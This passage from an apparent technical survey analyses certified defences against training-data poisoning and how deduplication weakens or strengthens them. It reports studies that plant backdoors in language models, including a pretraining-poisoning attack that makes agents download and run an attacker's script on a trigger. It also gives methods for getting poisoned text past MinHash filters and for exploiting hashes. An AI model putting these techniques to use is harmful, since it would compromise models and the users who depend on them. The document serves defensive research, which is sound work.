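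Distinct points can reach more parts. A source with m distinct points reaches at most m parts, and of course no more than P, the total number. If the hash scatters the points at random, some of them land together. Each part has a chance of (1 − 1/P)^m of escaping all m points, so the average number of parts reached is

P × (1 − (1 − 1/P)^m).

If a source contributes 250 points, they fall in about 158 of the 250 parts, and the number rarely differs from this by more than ten. A certificate from 250 models can cover changes to at most about 125 parts, so partition aggregation with these settings can't certify any prediction against such a source. The table applies the formula to sources of several sizes.

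| Distinct points from one source | Parts (P) | Parts reached on average | Largest possible certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38, as from the blogger's tarpit | 250 | 35 | about 125 |
| 250 | 250 | 158 | about 125 |
| 250 | 500 | 197 | about 250 |
| 7,000, as from a well-stocked expired domain | 250 | 250 | about 125 |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,709 | about 1,500 |

Collisions help little when the source is small compared with the number of parts. With 3,000 parts, the median MNIST certificate of 509 corresponds to about 558 randomly placed images. Collisions help more in the third row, which has the same number of parts as Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment. The median certificate in that experiment was 249, one short of covering 250 points. Scattered at random, 250 points would reach only about 197 parts.

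However, an average is not a guarantee against an attacker who knows the hash. By generating about 1,500 random rewordings of a text, the attacker can expect to find at least one for each of 250 parts, and can then publish only those 250.

A developer could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the hash after collecting the data. The attacker would then have to choose the points without knowing which parts they will land in. With 500 parts, the chance that 250 distinct points all land in different parts is less than one in 10^33, so a certificate of 249 would in practice protect against 250 inserted points. This follows from counting parts, whereas Ghitu and Wicker's own bound counts every point in full.

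Counting parts also lets developers check a suspect source without retraining, if they have recorded where their data came from. If the points from one domain lie in 60 parts, every prediction with a certificate of at least 60 would have been the same had the developer left that domain out. The check doesn't show what the model would have predicted if trained on the domain's original, unpoisoned pages, because those might have belonged to other parts.

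### Near-duplicates and altered points

With Levine and Feizi's pixel-sum hash, whether two pictures share a part has little to do with how similar they look. Raising one colour value by a single step moves a picture to the next part, so an attacker can make 250 versions of a photograph that look identical and land in 250 different parts. Resizing or re-encoding a picture will usually move it too, even if nobody intends this. But a mirror image stays in the same part as the original because it has the same sum, although most of its pixels have moved.

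Preprocessing can make this worse. Levine and Feizi hash the traffic-sign photographs at their original size, then resize them all to 48 by 48 pixels for training. Two files with different resolutions can therefore go into different parts even though they become almost the same training image.

Altering a point is equivalent to deleting it and inserting a new one, so it can change two parts. Suppose an attacker buys a domain and replaces all 250 of its images. If the old and new images are assigned at random to 250 parts, the attack changes about 216 parts on average, compared with 158 for inserting 250 images.

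If the altered version has the same hash as the original, only one part changes. The pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so relabelling an image never moves it to another part. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine relabelled images, even though each relabelling adds two to the symmetric difference, which would allow for only four.

The variant of Levine and Feizi's method that defends only against label flips counts all label changes to copies of the same image as one flip. If a dishonest annotator relabels 50 copies of one photograph, that counts as only one flip toward the certificate's limit.

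This variant does not reduce the count for near-duplicates in this way. It sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in rotation. Versions of a picture that differ only in their last few pixels are normally adjacent in the sorted list, so with 250 parts, 250 such versions go to 250 different parts. An annotator who relabels all of them can therefore affect every vote.

### How many poisoned points a part can tolerate

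Partition aggregation assumes that one poisoned point is enough to control a model, which is very cautious. In practice, an attacker with 250 points has to choose between reaching many parts and putting enough poison into each one to change its model's vote. If that takes five points per model, 250 points can change at most 50 votes.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, turn this into a proof for label flips. For each part, they calculate how many labels an attacker must flip to make its model vote for a given class. They then find the fewest flips, in total across all parts, that would change the overall result, and the certificate is one less than that number.

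Suppose ten models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a photograph. Eight vote "cat" and two vote "dog", and "dog" wins ties, so an attacker must switch three votes to change the result. The ordinary certificate assumes that one poisoned point can switch a vote, so it is 2. But if switching each "cat" vote takes four label flips in that model's part, the attacker needs 12 flips, and the certificate is 11.

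For a known source, the same calculation can give an even better result. Suppose one annotator supplied 20 labels, two in each of the ten parts. Two flips are too few to change any part's "cat" vote, so the prediction is safe from this annotator even though 20 is well above the certificate of 11. The same 20 labels could change the prediction if they were concentrated in three parts, with at least four in each. Spreading a source's points widely is the worst case for an ordinary certificate, but it can be the safest arrangement when the proof accounts for each part's tolerance.

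On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, with the training data split into ten parts, certified the median image against up to 26.5% more label flips than the ordinary method did with 1,000 parts. Bigger parts give each model more unaltered labels to outweigh the flipped ones. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, which are mathematically equivalent to a simpler kind of model, and covers only attackers who change labels. An attacker who can write new points can also choose which parts they land in.

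### Finite Aggregation: when points share models

Ordinary partition aggregation divides the data among P models, so each point is used to train only one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains larger certificates by using each point to train d models. A hash divides the data into P × d slices, and a fixed rule assigns each slice to d of the P × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/P of the data, so accuracy hardly changes, but the developer must train d times as many models. On CIFAR-10 with P = 50, increasing the number of models from 50 to 1,600 raised the share of images certified as correct against ten insertions or deletions from 46.4% to 50.3%.

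The improvement comes from checking which models each slice can affect. If a poisoned slice makes a model switch from the winner to a rival, the winner's lead over that rival shrinks by two votes. If the model was voting for a third class, the lead shrinks by one, and if it was already voting for the rival, nothing changes. To certify a prediction against k points, Wang and colleagues add up how much the k most harmful slices could shrink the lead and check that the winner would keep it.

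The Finite Aggregation paper illustrates this with a toy example. In an ordinary ensemble of six models, three vote "cat" and the other three vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned point can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, producing a tie. With Finite Aggregation there are twelve models. Six vote "cat", and two vote for each of the other classes. Each slice of the training data goes to two neighbouring models, which in this example never both vote "cat". One poisoned point can therefore reduce the lead of four votes by at most three, so "cat" still wins.

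The proof gives a looser bound than necessary for many points from one source. It starts with the exact set of models that the changed points reach. It then adds up the damage slice by slice, which counts a model twice if two poisoned slices reach it, and assumes that every changed point is in a different slice.

Exact copies go into the same slice, so together they reach only d models, or 1/P of the ensemble. Under the theorem as stated, each copy would still count separately, because Wang and colleagues define the training data as a multiset, in which repeats count. But the proof supports counting all the copies as one, as in ordinary partition aggregation.

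The number of models that distinct points reach together depends on how much the sets they reach individually overlap. In the toy example, two neighbouring slices reach three models because they share one. The certificate assumes that poisoning both could reduce the lead by six votes, but the true maximum is five. An attacker who can choose the slices would avoid this overlap. If the points are scattered at random, the probability that none of them reaches a given model is (1 − 1/P)^m, as before. With P = 250, a source of 250 distinct points reaches about 63% of the models on average, whatever d is.

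Wang and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for attackers who can poison only certain slices. They apply it to an attacker who must use the same poisoned data against all test images. Under one insertion or deletion, adding this constraint raised the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.9% to 68.8% (for P = 50 and d = 1). The same theorem would cover any number of points from a source that could reach only a known group of slices. Assigning points to slices by a hash of the source's name might confine a source in this way, but a hash of the content doesn't, because an attacker can write a point for any slice.

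### Bagging charges for every copy

Bagging draws its random samples from a list in which every copy of a document is a separate entry. If an attacker adds 250 points to the 60,000 in Jia and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a sample of 100 contains none of them with probability (60,000 / 60,250)^100, or about 66%. The other 34% of samples contain at least one of the attacker's points, whether or not those points are copies.

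For attacks that only insert points, Jia and colleagues' result simplifies to a short condition. With n original points and samples of size s, a prediction is safe from r inserted points if the winner's lead, as a fraction of all votes, is greater than

(1 + r/n)^s − 1.

Certifying a prediction against one inserted document requires a vote lead of about 0.17 percentage points, and certifying it against 250 copies of that document requires about 52 percentage points. At this setting, even a unanimous vote can tolerate only 417 inserted points. Partition aggregation would count all 250 copies as a single change.

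This bound is already the best possible without assumptions about how the models learn, so a better proof could not count copies of a text as fewer poisoned points. Jia and colleagues don't discuss copies, but the worst case requires only one distinct poisoned text. For example, a learning method could vote for the attacker's class whenever its sample contains at least one copy of the poisoned text. With this method, 250 copies of the text would contaminate exactly as many samples as 250 different poisoned texts.

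Other ways of drawing samples have the same weakness. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives certificates for bagging with and without replacement, and for *binomial selection*, in which each point, and therefore each copy of a point, enters a sample independently with a fixed probability. For large datasets and samples, the three methods require nearly the same lead.

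Exact copies can reach many more models under random selection than under hash-based partitioning, although Wang and colleagues' conference slides relate both methods to Finite Aggregation. The slides describe ordinary partition aggregation as Finite Aggregation with d = 1, and bagging and other random selection as the limit when d is infinite. With P = 250, a hash sends 250 copies to the same 0.4% of models, however large d is. If each copy instead has an independent 1-in-250 chance of entering a sample, together they reach 63% of the samples.

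Replacing the random draw with a hash would remove this penalty. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes *hash bagging*, which uses a hash to decide which points go into each sample, to control how many models any one poisoned point can influence. If the hash depends only on a point's content, all its copies go to the same models, so together they influence no more models than one copy does.

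Random sampling has an advantage when the points are distinct, because the attacker can't choose which models they reach. If each model trains on a random 1/250 of the data, 250 distinct points reach about 63% of the models on average. In partition aggregation with 250 parts, an attacker who knows the hash can reach every model with the same number of points.

### Differential privacy becomes empty quickly

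Under differential privacy, a copy is simply another record, so 100 copies count as 100 changes. The group-privacy formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* gives the guarantee for m records at once:

- ε becomes mε.
- δ becomes δ × (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The table uses ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The last column gives the highest probability that the guarantee allows for a bad outcome, such as a working backdoor, after an attacker adds the poisoned points. Without those points, the outcome has a one-in-a-million chance.

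| Points from the source | Factor e^(mε) | New δ | Highest probability allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.13 | 15% |
| 13 | 442,413 | 2.6 | no limit |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 1.6 × 10^38 | no limit |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out once the new δ passes 1, which happens at 13 points with these settings. Even without δ, the guarantee would be too weak to be useful for a source of 100 points, because an outcome with a probability of one in 10^43 on clean data could become certain after poisoning.

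Ma and colleagues express the same weakness as the number of points an attacker needs. When δ = 0, an attacker must alter at least ln(τ)/ε points, rounded up, to reduce the distance between the trained model and their target by a factor of τ. At ε = 1, the theorem doesn't rule out a tenfold reduction with three points or a thousandfold reduction with seven.

Certificates for single predictions are just as small. *Unraveling the Connections* gives a formula based on the model's average confidence in its top two classes. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a prediction with 99% confidence in one class and 1% in the next is certified against 2 poisoned points. Complete confidence raises that to only 6. Covering a source of 100 points at 99% confidence would require an ε of about 0.02, which takes far more noise, and noise tends to lower the model's confidence.

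In standard private training, exact copies can be closer to the worst case than unrelated texts. The algorithm limits how far each point can push the model in one step, then adds noise. Identical points push in the same direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of unrelated points partly cancel out. The general group-privacy formula gives the same bound for both.

An attack can still fail when the guarantee is empty. Ma and colleagues' attacks on private learners did less damage than the theoretical bound allowed, though they could not tell how much of the gap came from weak attacks and how much from a loose bound. A developer can avoid the group formula by treating everything from one user as a single record, but this needs more noise for the same ε.

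### The same 250 points under each defence

The final table compares the defences against a source that adds 250 points to a training set of 60,000 or, for the label-flip variant, relabels 250 existing points. Each model trains on about 1/250 of the data. In the label-flip variant, each model also uses all the images without labels. The percentages, calculated from the proofs, are the share of models that the source can reach. The last column gives what the original papers state.

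| Defence | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Unrelated texts or images | Stated in the papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partition aggregation | 0.4% | up to 100%; about 63% if scattered at random | up to 100%; about 63% if scattered at random | Changed parts can't outnumber changed points; repeats count once |
| Label-flip variant | 0.4% | up to 100% | up to 100% | All label changes to one repeated image count as one flip |
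| Finite Aggregation | 0.4% | up to 100%; about 63% if scattered at random | up to 100%; about 63% if scattered at random | The theorem counts points; the proof first counts slices |
| Bagging and binomial selection | about 63% | about 63% | about 63% | The certificate depends on the number of poisoned points |
| Differential privacy (ε = 1, δ = 0.00001) | no guarantee from 13 points | no guarantee from 13 points | no guarantee from 13 points | The group-privacy formula depends on the number of records |

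## Does removing duplicates make a certificate worth more?

Developers of language models usually delete duplicate text before training, because repeats waste computing time and make models more likely to reproduce their training data. If deduplication reduced everything one attacker published to a single document, a certificate of 1 would cover the attack.

Removing duplicates works against plain copies but mostly fails against an attacker who varies the text. It can even make a certificate worth less, because an attacker can use a filter that deletes one document for resembling another to delete other people's documents.

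### Exact matching and MinHash

To remove exact duplicates, a developer hashes each document and keeps one document per hash value. Changing one comma changes the hash, so this method catches only perfect copies. Some developers also search for long passages that recur in otherwise different documents. They use a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text that puts identical passages next to each other. They commonly delete repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

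Exact deduplication helps defences that count every copy separately. In the MNIST example for bagging, it cuts the vote lead needed to withstand 250 copies of a poisoned point from 52 percentage points to 0.17. Under differential privacy, it reduces the count from 250 records to one. It doesn't help partition aggregation, which already counts all the copies as one.

Near-copies are harder to find. Checking every pair in a collection of a billion documents would take about 500 quadrillion comparisons. MinHash avoids this by comparing short signatures. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) chose the settings below for FineWeb.

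1. **List the phrases.** The program lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. The similarity s of two documents is the number of these phrases that they share, divided by the number that occur in either.
2. **Compute a signature.** A hash function gives each phrase a number, and the program stores only the smallest number in the document. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions.
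3. **Look for matches.** The program divides the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket.
4. **Form clusters.** If A matches B and B matches C, all three join one cluster, even if A and C don't match. The program keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster and deletes the rest.

The second step works because a hash function in effect shuffles the phrases into a random order. Among all the phrases in the two documents, each is equally likely to come first. The documents store the same smallest number only if the phrase that comes first occurs in both, and the chance of that is s.

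With r numbers per bucket, a whole bucket agrees with probability s^r. All b buckets therefore fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b, and the chance that the two documents match is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

FineWeb's filter uses 14 buckets of 8 hashes each (b = 14, r = 8). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter with 450 buckets of 20.

| Similarity (s) | Chance of a match, 14 buckets of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 buckets of 20 |
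| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | practically 100% |

Both filters are designed to catch documents that are at least about 75% similar, but replacing about one word in 20 can bring a copy below that threshold. A document of 504 words has 500 five-word phrases, and replacing one word changes five of them. If ten well-spaced words are replaced, the two versions share 450 of their 550 distinct phrases, a similarity of 0.82, and FineWeb's filter matches them 96% of the time. With 25 replacements, the similarity falls to 0.6 and the chance of a match to 21%. With 50, or about one word in ten, the similarity is one third and the chance is 0.2%.

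More recent developers combine the methods. Dolma 3, the training set described in *Olmo 3* (2025), went through exact deduplication, then MinHash with a check of the matched documents' actual similarity, and then a suffix-array search for repeated passages.

### Poison that gets past the filter

The first weakness of document-level filters is that they compare whole documents, while an attacker may control only a small part of each. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter to their simulation of poisoned comments, it made no difference to how many survived. The reason is that a shared comment barely raises the similarity of two pages. If the same 38-word comment appears on two otherwise unrelated pages of 500 words, the pages share 34 phrases out of 958, a similarity of under 4%. By the formula, FineWeb's filter would match them less than once in ten billion tries.

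A search for repeated passages is a better defence against this, but comments of that length contain roughly 50 tokens, which is the usual minimum for a match. An attacker can also break up longer passages. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, made ten versions of each of a set of 100-token passages, changing a few tokens in each version. Four evenly spaced changes were enough to leave no shared run of 50 tokens.

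The changes hardly reduced how much the model learned from the passages. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books containing these passages, then tested how well its predictions distinguished them from new ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Ten exact copies of a passage gave 0.90, ten versions with four random changes each gave 0.87, and a single copy gave 0.59.

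In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-copy adds to memorisation compared with an exact copy. They continued training four models from different developers, each with one to three billion parameters. A near-copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced added about 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Inserting one random token after every 20 left no shared run longer than 20 tokens, but the near-copy still added 0.83 times as much as an exact copy.

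If an attacker replaces one word in ten throughout a document, MinHash almost never matches the result to the original, yet the model may memorise 250 such versions about as well as 160 exact copies. That comparison assumes the ratio holds for so many versions and for words as well as tokens. Memorising a passage is also different from learning a backdoor, which these experiments didn't test.

Real datasets contain many such near-copies even after filtering. In SlimPajama, a public training set whose makers had removed near-duplicate documents, Shilov and colleagues found that a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 versions that differed in at most a tenth of their tokens. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), compared models trained with and without deduplication. For passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times,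 exact deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages that occurred more than about 100 times, deduplication didn't help, possibly because so many near-copies remained.

Automatic text generators can evade deduplication without altering copies. Of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain, 98% were unique, and every deliberate mistake that they confirmed by hand occurred only once in the collection. Deduplication also removed very few of the archived pages from Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes tarpit, but most of those from the blogger's tarpit.

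### Varied documents that teach the same backdoor

An attacker can also write documents that share almost nothing except the backdoor. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues used this approach in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* to attack *agents*, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They wanted an agent to download and run an attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared.

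A language model wrote the poison from a plan that covered 20 technical domains, with 500 topics in each. Each topic could be written in up to 50 styles, such as forum answers, changelogs and manual pages, giving up to 500,000 combinations of topic and style. In one design, each document was a sample conversation in which the assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. In the other, each document stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software update.

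There were also two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some computers.

Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The table gives the share of about 1,000 test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

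| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated as fact, file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Stated as fact, rare punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Sample conversation, file path | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Sample conversation, rare punctuation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes success more likely. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the more effective poison and trigger. Results also varied a lot between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized model with the same poison and trigger.

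Lower doses were much less effective. With the rare-punctuation trigger and the largest model, the backdoor succeeded on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the tokens) and on 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005%). Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each dose and attribute the higher rate at the lower dose to chance. Five other runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, never succeeded. So 250 documents, which were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, were too few for this harder one, at least with this poison.

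Hu and colleagues added the poison to FineWeb after its deduplication, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of it a duplicate filter would have removed. The filter would probably have removed little, because two documents that share only a trigger and a short command have a similarity close to zero. The command, which the model has to memorise word for word, is identical in every poisoned document, but the surrounding text varies and largely determines each document's MinHash signature.

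Repetition can be effective when no filter removes it, so an attacker may not always need this variety. Graf and colleagues drew the poison for each training run from only 40 short texts. At their lowest dose, each text must have appeared about 260 times in the largest model's training data, and that model's preferences still shifted. However, none of these experiments varies the number of distinct poisoned documents while keeping the total fixed. Hu and colleagues' two designs differ in the number of styles, but also in the documents' content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of variety. It therefore remains unclear how many distinct documents one repeated document can replace.

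### Repeats that survive or arise after filtering

Even one poisoned document may end up in the training data many times, partly because developers deliberately limit deduplication.

FineWeb combines 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all of them, which shrank the data from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. To their surprise, a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained without any deduplication. In one old snapshot, the 10% of the text that the filter kept was worse than the 90% it removed, with more advertising and bad formatting. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many snapshots, so the filter had deleted most of their older copies.

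Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave a better model. As a result, a poisoned page that stays online can contribute one copy per snapshot, up to 96 copies. The real number will usually be lower, because Common Crawl returns to unchanged pages less often. Penedo and colleagues suspect that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Developers thus have good reasons not to filter harder when an attacker has only a few dozen copies.

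Duplicates also get through because many developers split their data into shards, to divide the work among computers, and look for near-copies only within each shard. *DataComp-LM* (2024) measured the effect on a recreation of the RefinedWeb dataset, which had gone through MinHash and passage-level deduplication in 16 shards. A single MinHash pass over all the shards together would still have removed 45% of the dataset's two billion documents. Dolma 3 used 32 shards for its MinHash step. If an attacker's 250 near-copies are scattered at random over 32 shards, the filter will almost certainly leave one in each shard, for a total of 32 instead of one.

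Other repeats are intentional. Developers often *upsample* documents they consider good, meaning they include them several times. Olmo 3 was trained once through 5.9 trillion tokens, then on a smaller mix that included the highest-quality part of the same data, so a document with a high quality score could appear in both stages. Quality scores give little protection against poison. Zhang and colleagues found that one widely used classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

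Finally, a developer may train on the same data for several *epochs*, or complete passes. One epoch is common for web text, but fine-tuning often uses more. Hu and colleagues trained their agents for five epochs on the main fine-tuning set, so a poisoned example there would have influenced the model five times.

These repeats affect a certificate differently depending on when they arise. Repeating the data over several epochs doesn't weaken the certificate, because the voting proofs hold for any training method inside each model, and the accounting for differential privacy already includes every pass. Repeats in the training list don't weaken it under partition aggregation either, but under bagging each one counts separately. If the developer's upsampling rule includes every inserted document five times, the limit of 417 inserted points in the MNIST example covers only 83 documents from an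 attacker.

### How one insertion becomes several changes

Filtering can also turn a single inserted document into two changes to the training data. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article, and an attacker posts a near-copy with one false figure on another site. The filter puts both in one cluster and keeps one at random. Half the time, it deletes the genuine article and keeps the false one. A certificate calculated on the filtered data has to cover both the deletion and the addition.

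The *magnification factor* c measures this effect. It is the largest number of insertions and deletions in the output of a preprocessing step that a single insertion or deletion in its input can cause. Suppose an attacker makes j changes to the collected data. Taken one at a time, each alters the filtered data by at most c, so together they alter it by at most c × j. A certificate of k on the filtered data holds as long as c × j is no more than k. For the data as collected, it therefore guarantees only

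⌊k / c⌋ changes,

that is, k divided by c, rounded down.

With c = 2, a certificate of 9 after filtering is equivalent to a certificate of 4 before filtering. The factors of successive steps multiply, so if a filter with c = 2 is followed by a rule that repeats some documents up to three times, and the defence counts repeats, the combined factor can reach 6.

The attacker in the example has also deleted a page from a site they don't control. Certificates that cover only insertions, such as the simplified bagging formula, no longer apply if the filter turns an insertion into a deletion, even if the number of changes is small.

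The factor can be much larger than 2 when one document matches several clusters. Suppose 14 newspapers each print their own version of an agency report, and no two versions are close enough to match. An attacker adds a page that matches each version in a different bucket, so all 15 documents now form one cluster. If the filter keeps only the attacker's page, one insertion has removed 14 documents and added one, for a total of 15 changes.

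With FineWeb's buckets, 15 is also the maximum. If two documents match the attacker's page in the same bucket, all eight of their numbers in that bucket are the same as the page's, so the two documents also match each other and were already in the same cluster. A new page can therefore join at most one existing cluster per bucket, or 14 in total, and each cluster had only one surviving document that could be removed. Writing a page that matches 14 unrelated clusters may be difficult, but the hash functions are public, and a proof has to cover the case where the attacker succeeds.

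If the training examples for Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling assistant had first gone through this filter, the factor of 15 would shrink the median certificate from 249 to 16. With RefinedWeb's 450 buckets, the same argument gives a maximum of 451 changes, which would shrink the certificate to zero. RefinedWeb's filter separates near-copies from other documents more sharply, but its many buckets give a new page more ways to connect clusters.

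The limit of 15 depends on how the filter chooses which document to keep from each cluster. If it draws random numbers in sequence, one added document can shift every later draw and change which documents are kept throughout the dataset, much as one added point would change every part if points were assigned to parts in rotation. Keeping the document with the smallest content hash in each cluster avoids this.

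### Comparing the rules

The choice of deduplication rule matters more than how aggressively the rule filters. The table gives the factor for several common rules, assuming that any choice between documents depends only on their content. In the rows that mention a similarity score, two documents are near-copies if they score above a threshold, without using MinHash buckets.

| Rule | Worst effect of one insertion | Factor c |
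| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies: keep one | Adds one document | 1 |
| Exact copies: delete all | Adds one document or removes one | 1 |
| Exact copies of an image, whatever the label: keep one | Replaces a correctly labelled image with a mislabelled one | 2 |
| MinHash clusters with 14 buckets: keep one | Replaces 14 documents with one | 15 |
| Similarity score: delete every document that has a near-copy | Removes every document close to the new one | no fixed limit |
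| Similarity score: go through the documents in a fixed order and skip near-copies of those already kept | Reverses a whole chain of decisions | no fixed limit |
| Similarity score: form clusters and keep one | Merges every cluster close to the new document | no fixed limit |

Under the second-to-last rule, one insertion can set off a chain of changes. Suppose six documents are in a row, each a near-copy of only its immediate neighbours. The filter keeps the first, skips the second, and continues alternating, so it keeps documents 1, 3 and 5. An attacker then inserts a near-copy of document 1 ahead of it. The filter keeps the new document and skips 1, so it now keeps 2, skips 3, and ends up with the new document and 2, 4 and 6. That is seven changes from one insertion, and a longer chain would give more.

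A cluster rule handles this chain better because it puts all six documents in one cluster and keeps only one, so adding a seventh changes at most two documents. It does worse when a single document connects many clusters. Checking the actual similarity of MinHash matches, as Dolma 3's developers did, reduces false matches but can remove the limit of 15. Two documents that share a bucket with the attacker's page may each be similar enough to that page to pass the check but not similar enough to each other, so they can start out in separate clusters.

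Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that this magnification is a practical problem. The guarantee of differential privacy applies to the data that enter training after any filtering, and they used a duplicate filter to bypass it.

In one experiment, a photograph from CIFAR-10 served as a hub and 256 altered images as its spokes. A deduplication filter treats two images as duplicates if their similarity score is at least 0.9. Each spoke counts as a duplicate of the hub, but the spokes score only about 0.81 with one another. The filter therefore keeps all the spokes if the hub is absent, but if the hub is present, it treats the whole group as duplicates and keeps one image. Adding or removing that single photograph changes 256 training images.

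Debenedetti and colleagues then trained models with differential privacy and tested how reliably they could tell whether the hub had been in the data. The whole system's ε was at least 7.5 when the nominal ε was 1, and at least 22 when it was 3. The private training algorithm worked correctly, but its guarantee was for datasets that differ in one image, and after filtering the two datasets differed in 256. For a nominal ε of 1, group privacy still guarantees ε = 256 across 256 changes, which is far too weak to be useful.

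Debenedetti and colleagues' attacker wanted to learn about a photograph rather than change a prediction, and planted the spokes in advance. A poisoner could instead insert a hub among existing documents, and the web has plenty of templated pages that might serve as spokes. Their experiment doesn't show how often real datasets contain groups of documents that a single page could connect.

They also show that the problem isn't limited to duplicate filters. Many defences against poisoning remove suspiciously similar points, so whether one person's data survive depends on what others submit. A developer needs a separate magnification factor for each such filter before combining it with a certificate.

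Despite their results, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in the data exposes far more private information. Deduplication is also reasonable against poisoning. A filter that removes thousands of copies planted by a careless attacker is useful even if it weakens the worst-case guarantee, as long as the developer reports the certificate for the data as collected.

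### Splitting the data before filtering

Partition aggregation can avoid the loss if the developer first assigns the collected documents to parts by a hash of their content, then removes duplicates separately within each part. However much the filter magnifies a change, the effects stay inside one part, and the proof already allows for that part's vote to change. One insertion still changes at most one vote, so the full certificate applies to the collected data. This follows from Levine and Feizi's proof, provided that the filter's random choices in each part don't depend on other parts.

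The drawback is that a filter run within each part compares far fewer documents. It still catches exact copies, because they always go to the same part, but near-copies usually go to different parts. If 250 near-copies scatter over 500 parts and reach about 197 of them, a perfect filter within each part would remove only about 53, and the attacker would still influence all 197 parts. Filtering within parts may improve the models and dilute the poison, but it cannot reduce the number of parts an attacker reaches, so it cannot increase the certificate that way.

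Filtering before the split also makes a suspect domain harder to check. Removing the domain may bring back documents from other sites that the filter had deleted as near-copies, and these may belong to other parts. The developer therefore has to remove the domain from the collected data, run the filter again, and count every part whose contents change, not just the parts that contain the domain's documents. This still takes much less computation than retraining the models, but it requires keeping the documents the filter deleted.

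## Can the same proofs count domains or contributors?

The same proofs can count domains or contributors with small changes. A developer can cap the number of points from each source, split the data by source instead of by content, or use a form of differential privacy that treats everything from one user as a single record. Each method needs a reliable record of where every point came from. Each also tends to lower accuracy, because a dataset has fewer sources than points and the sources vary widely in size and subject.

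### Capping what each source contributes

A *contribution cap* keeps at most c points from any one source and discards the rest. If an attacker sets up a new source, it can add at most c points, and j new sources can add at most c × j. A certificate of k points covers them as long as c × j is no more than k, so it is worth

⌊k / c⌋ sources.

Suppose Ghitu and Wicker had bought their tool-calling examples from contractors and kept at most 10 from each. Their median certificate of 249 points would then cover 24 dishonest new contractors, or two if the cap were 100.

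Hijacking an existing source can make twice as many changes to the training set as adding a new one. The cap previously kept up to c genuine points from that source, and it now keeps up to c of the attacker's. If c genuine points are replaced by c of the attacker's, the symmetric difference is 2c, so the certificate covers only ⌊k / 2c⌋ hijacked sources, which is 12 contractors with a cap of 10 and one with a cap of 100. Some certificates avoid this doubling. Jia and colleagues count an altered point once, and the attacker in Rose and Oprea's framework can replace training examples but not insert or delete them. In both cases, a hijacked source counts as at most c changes.

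The limit of 2c also covers an attacker who uses the cap to push out genuine points. Suppose the cap keeps the 100 pages with the smallest content hashes from a forum of 5,000. An attacker with an ordinary account can replace all 100 by writing 100 posts with even smaller hashes. That makes 100 removals and 100 additions, or 2c changes, so a certificate that covers one hijacked source still holds, although the attacker didn't need to hijack the forum. With a secret number in the hash, as described earlier for partitions, only about two of the attacker's 100 posts would get in.

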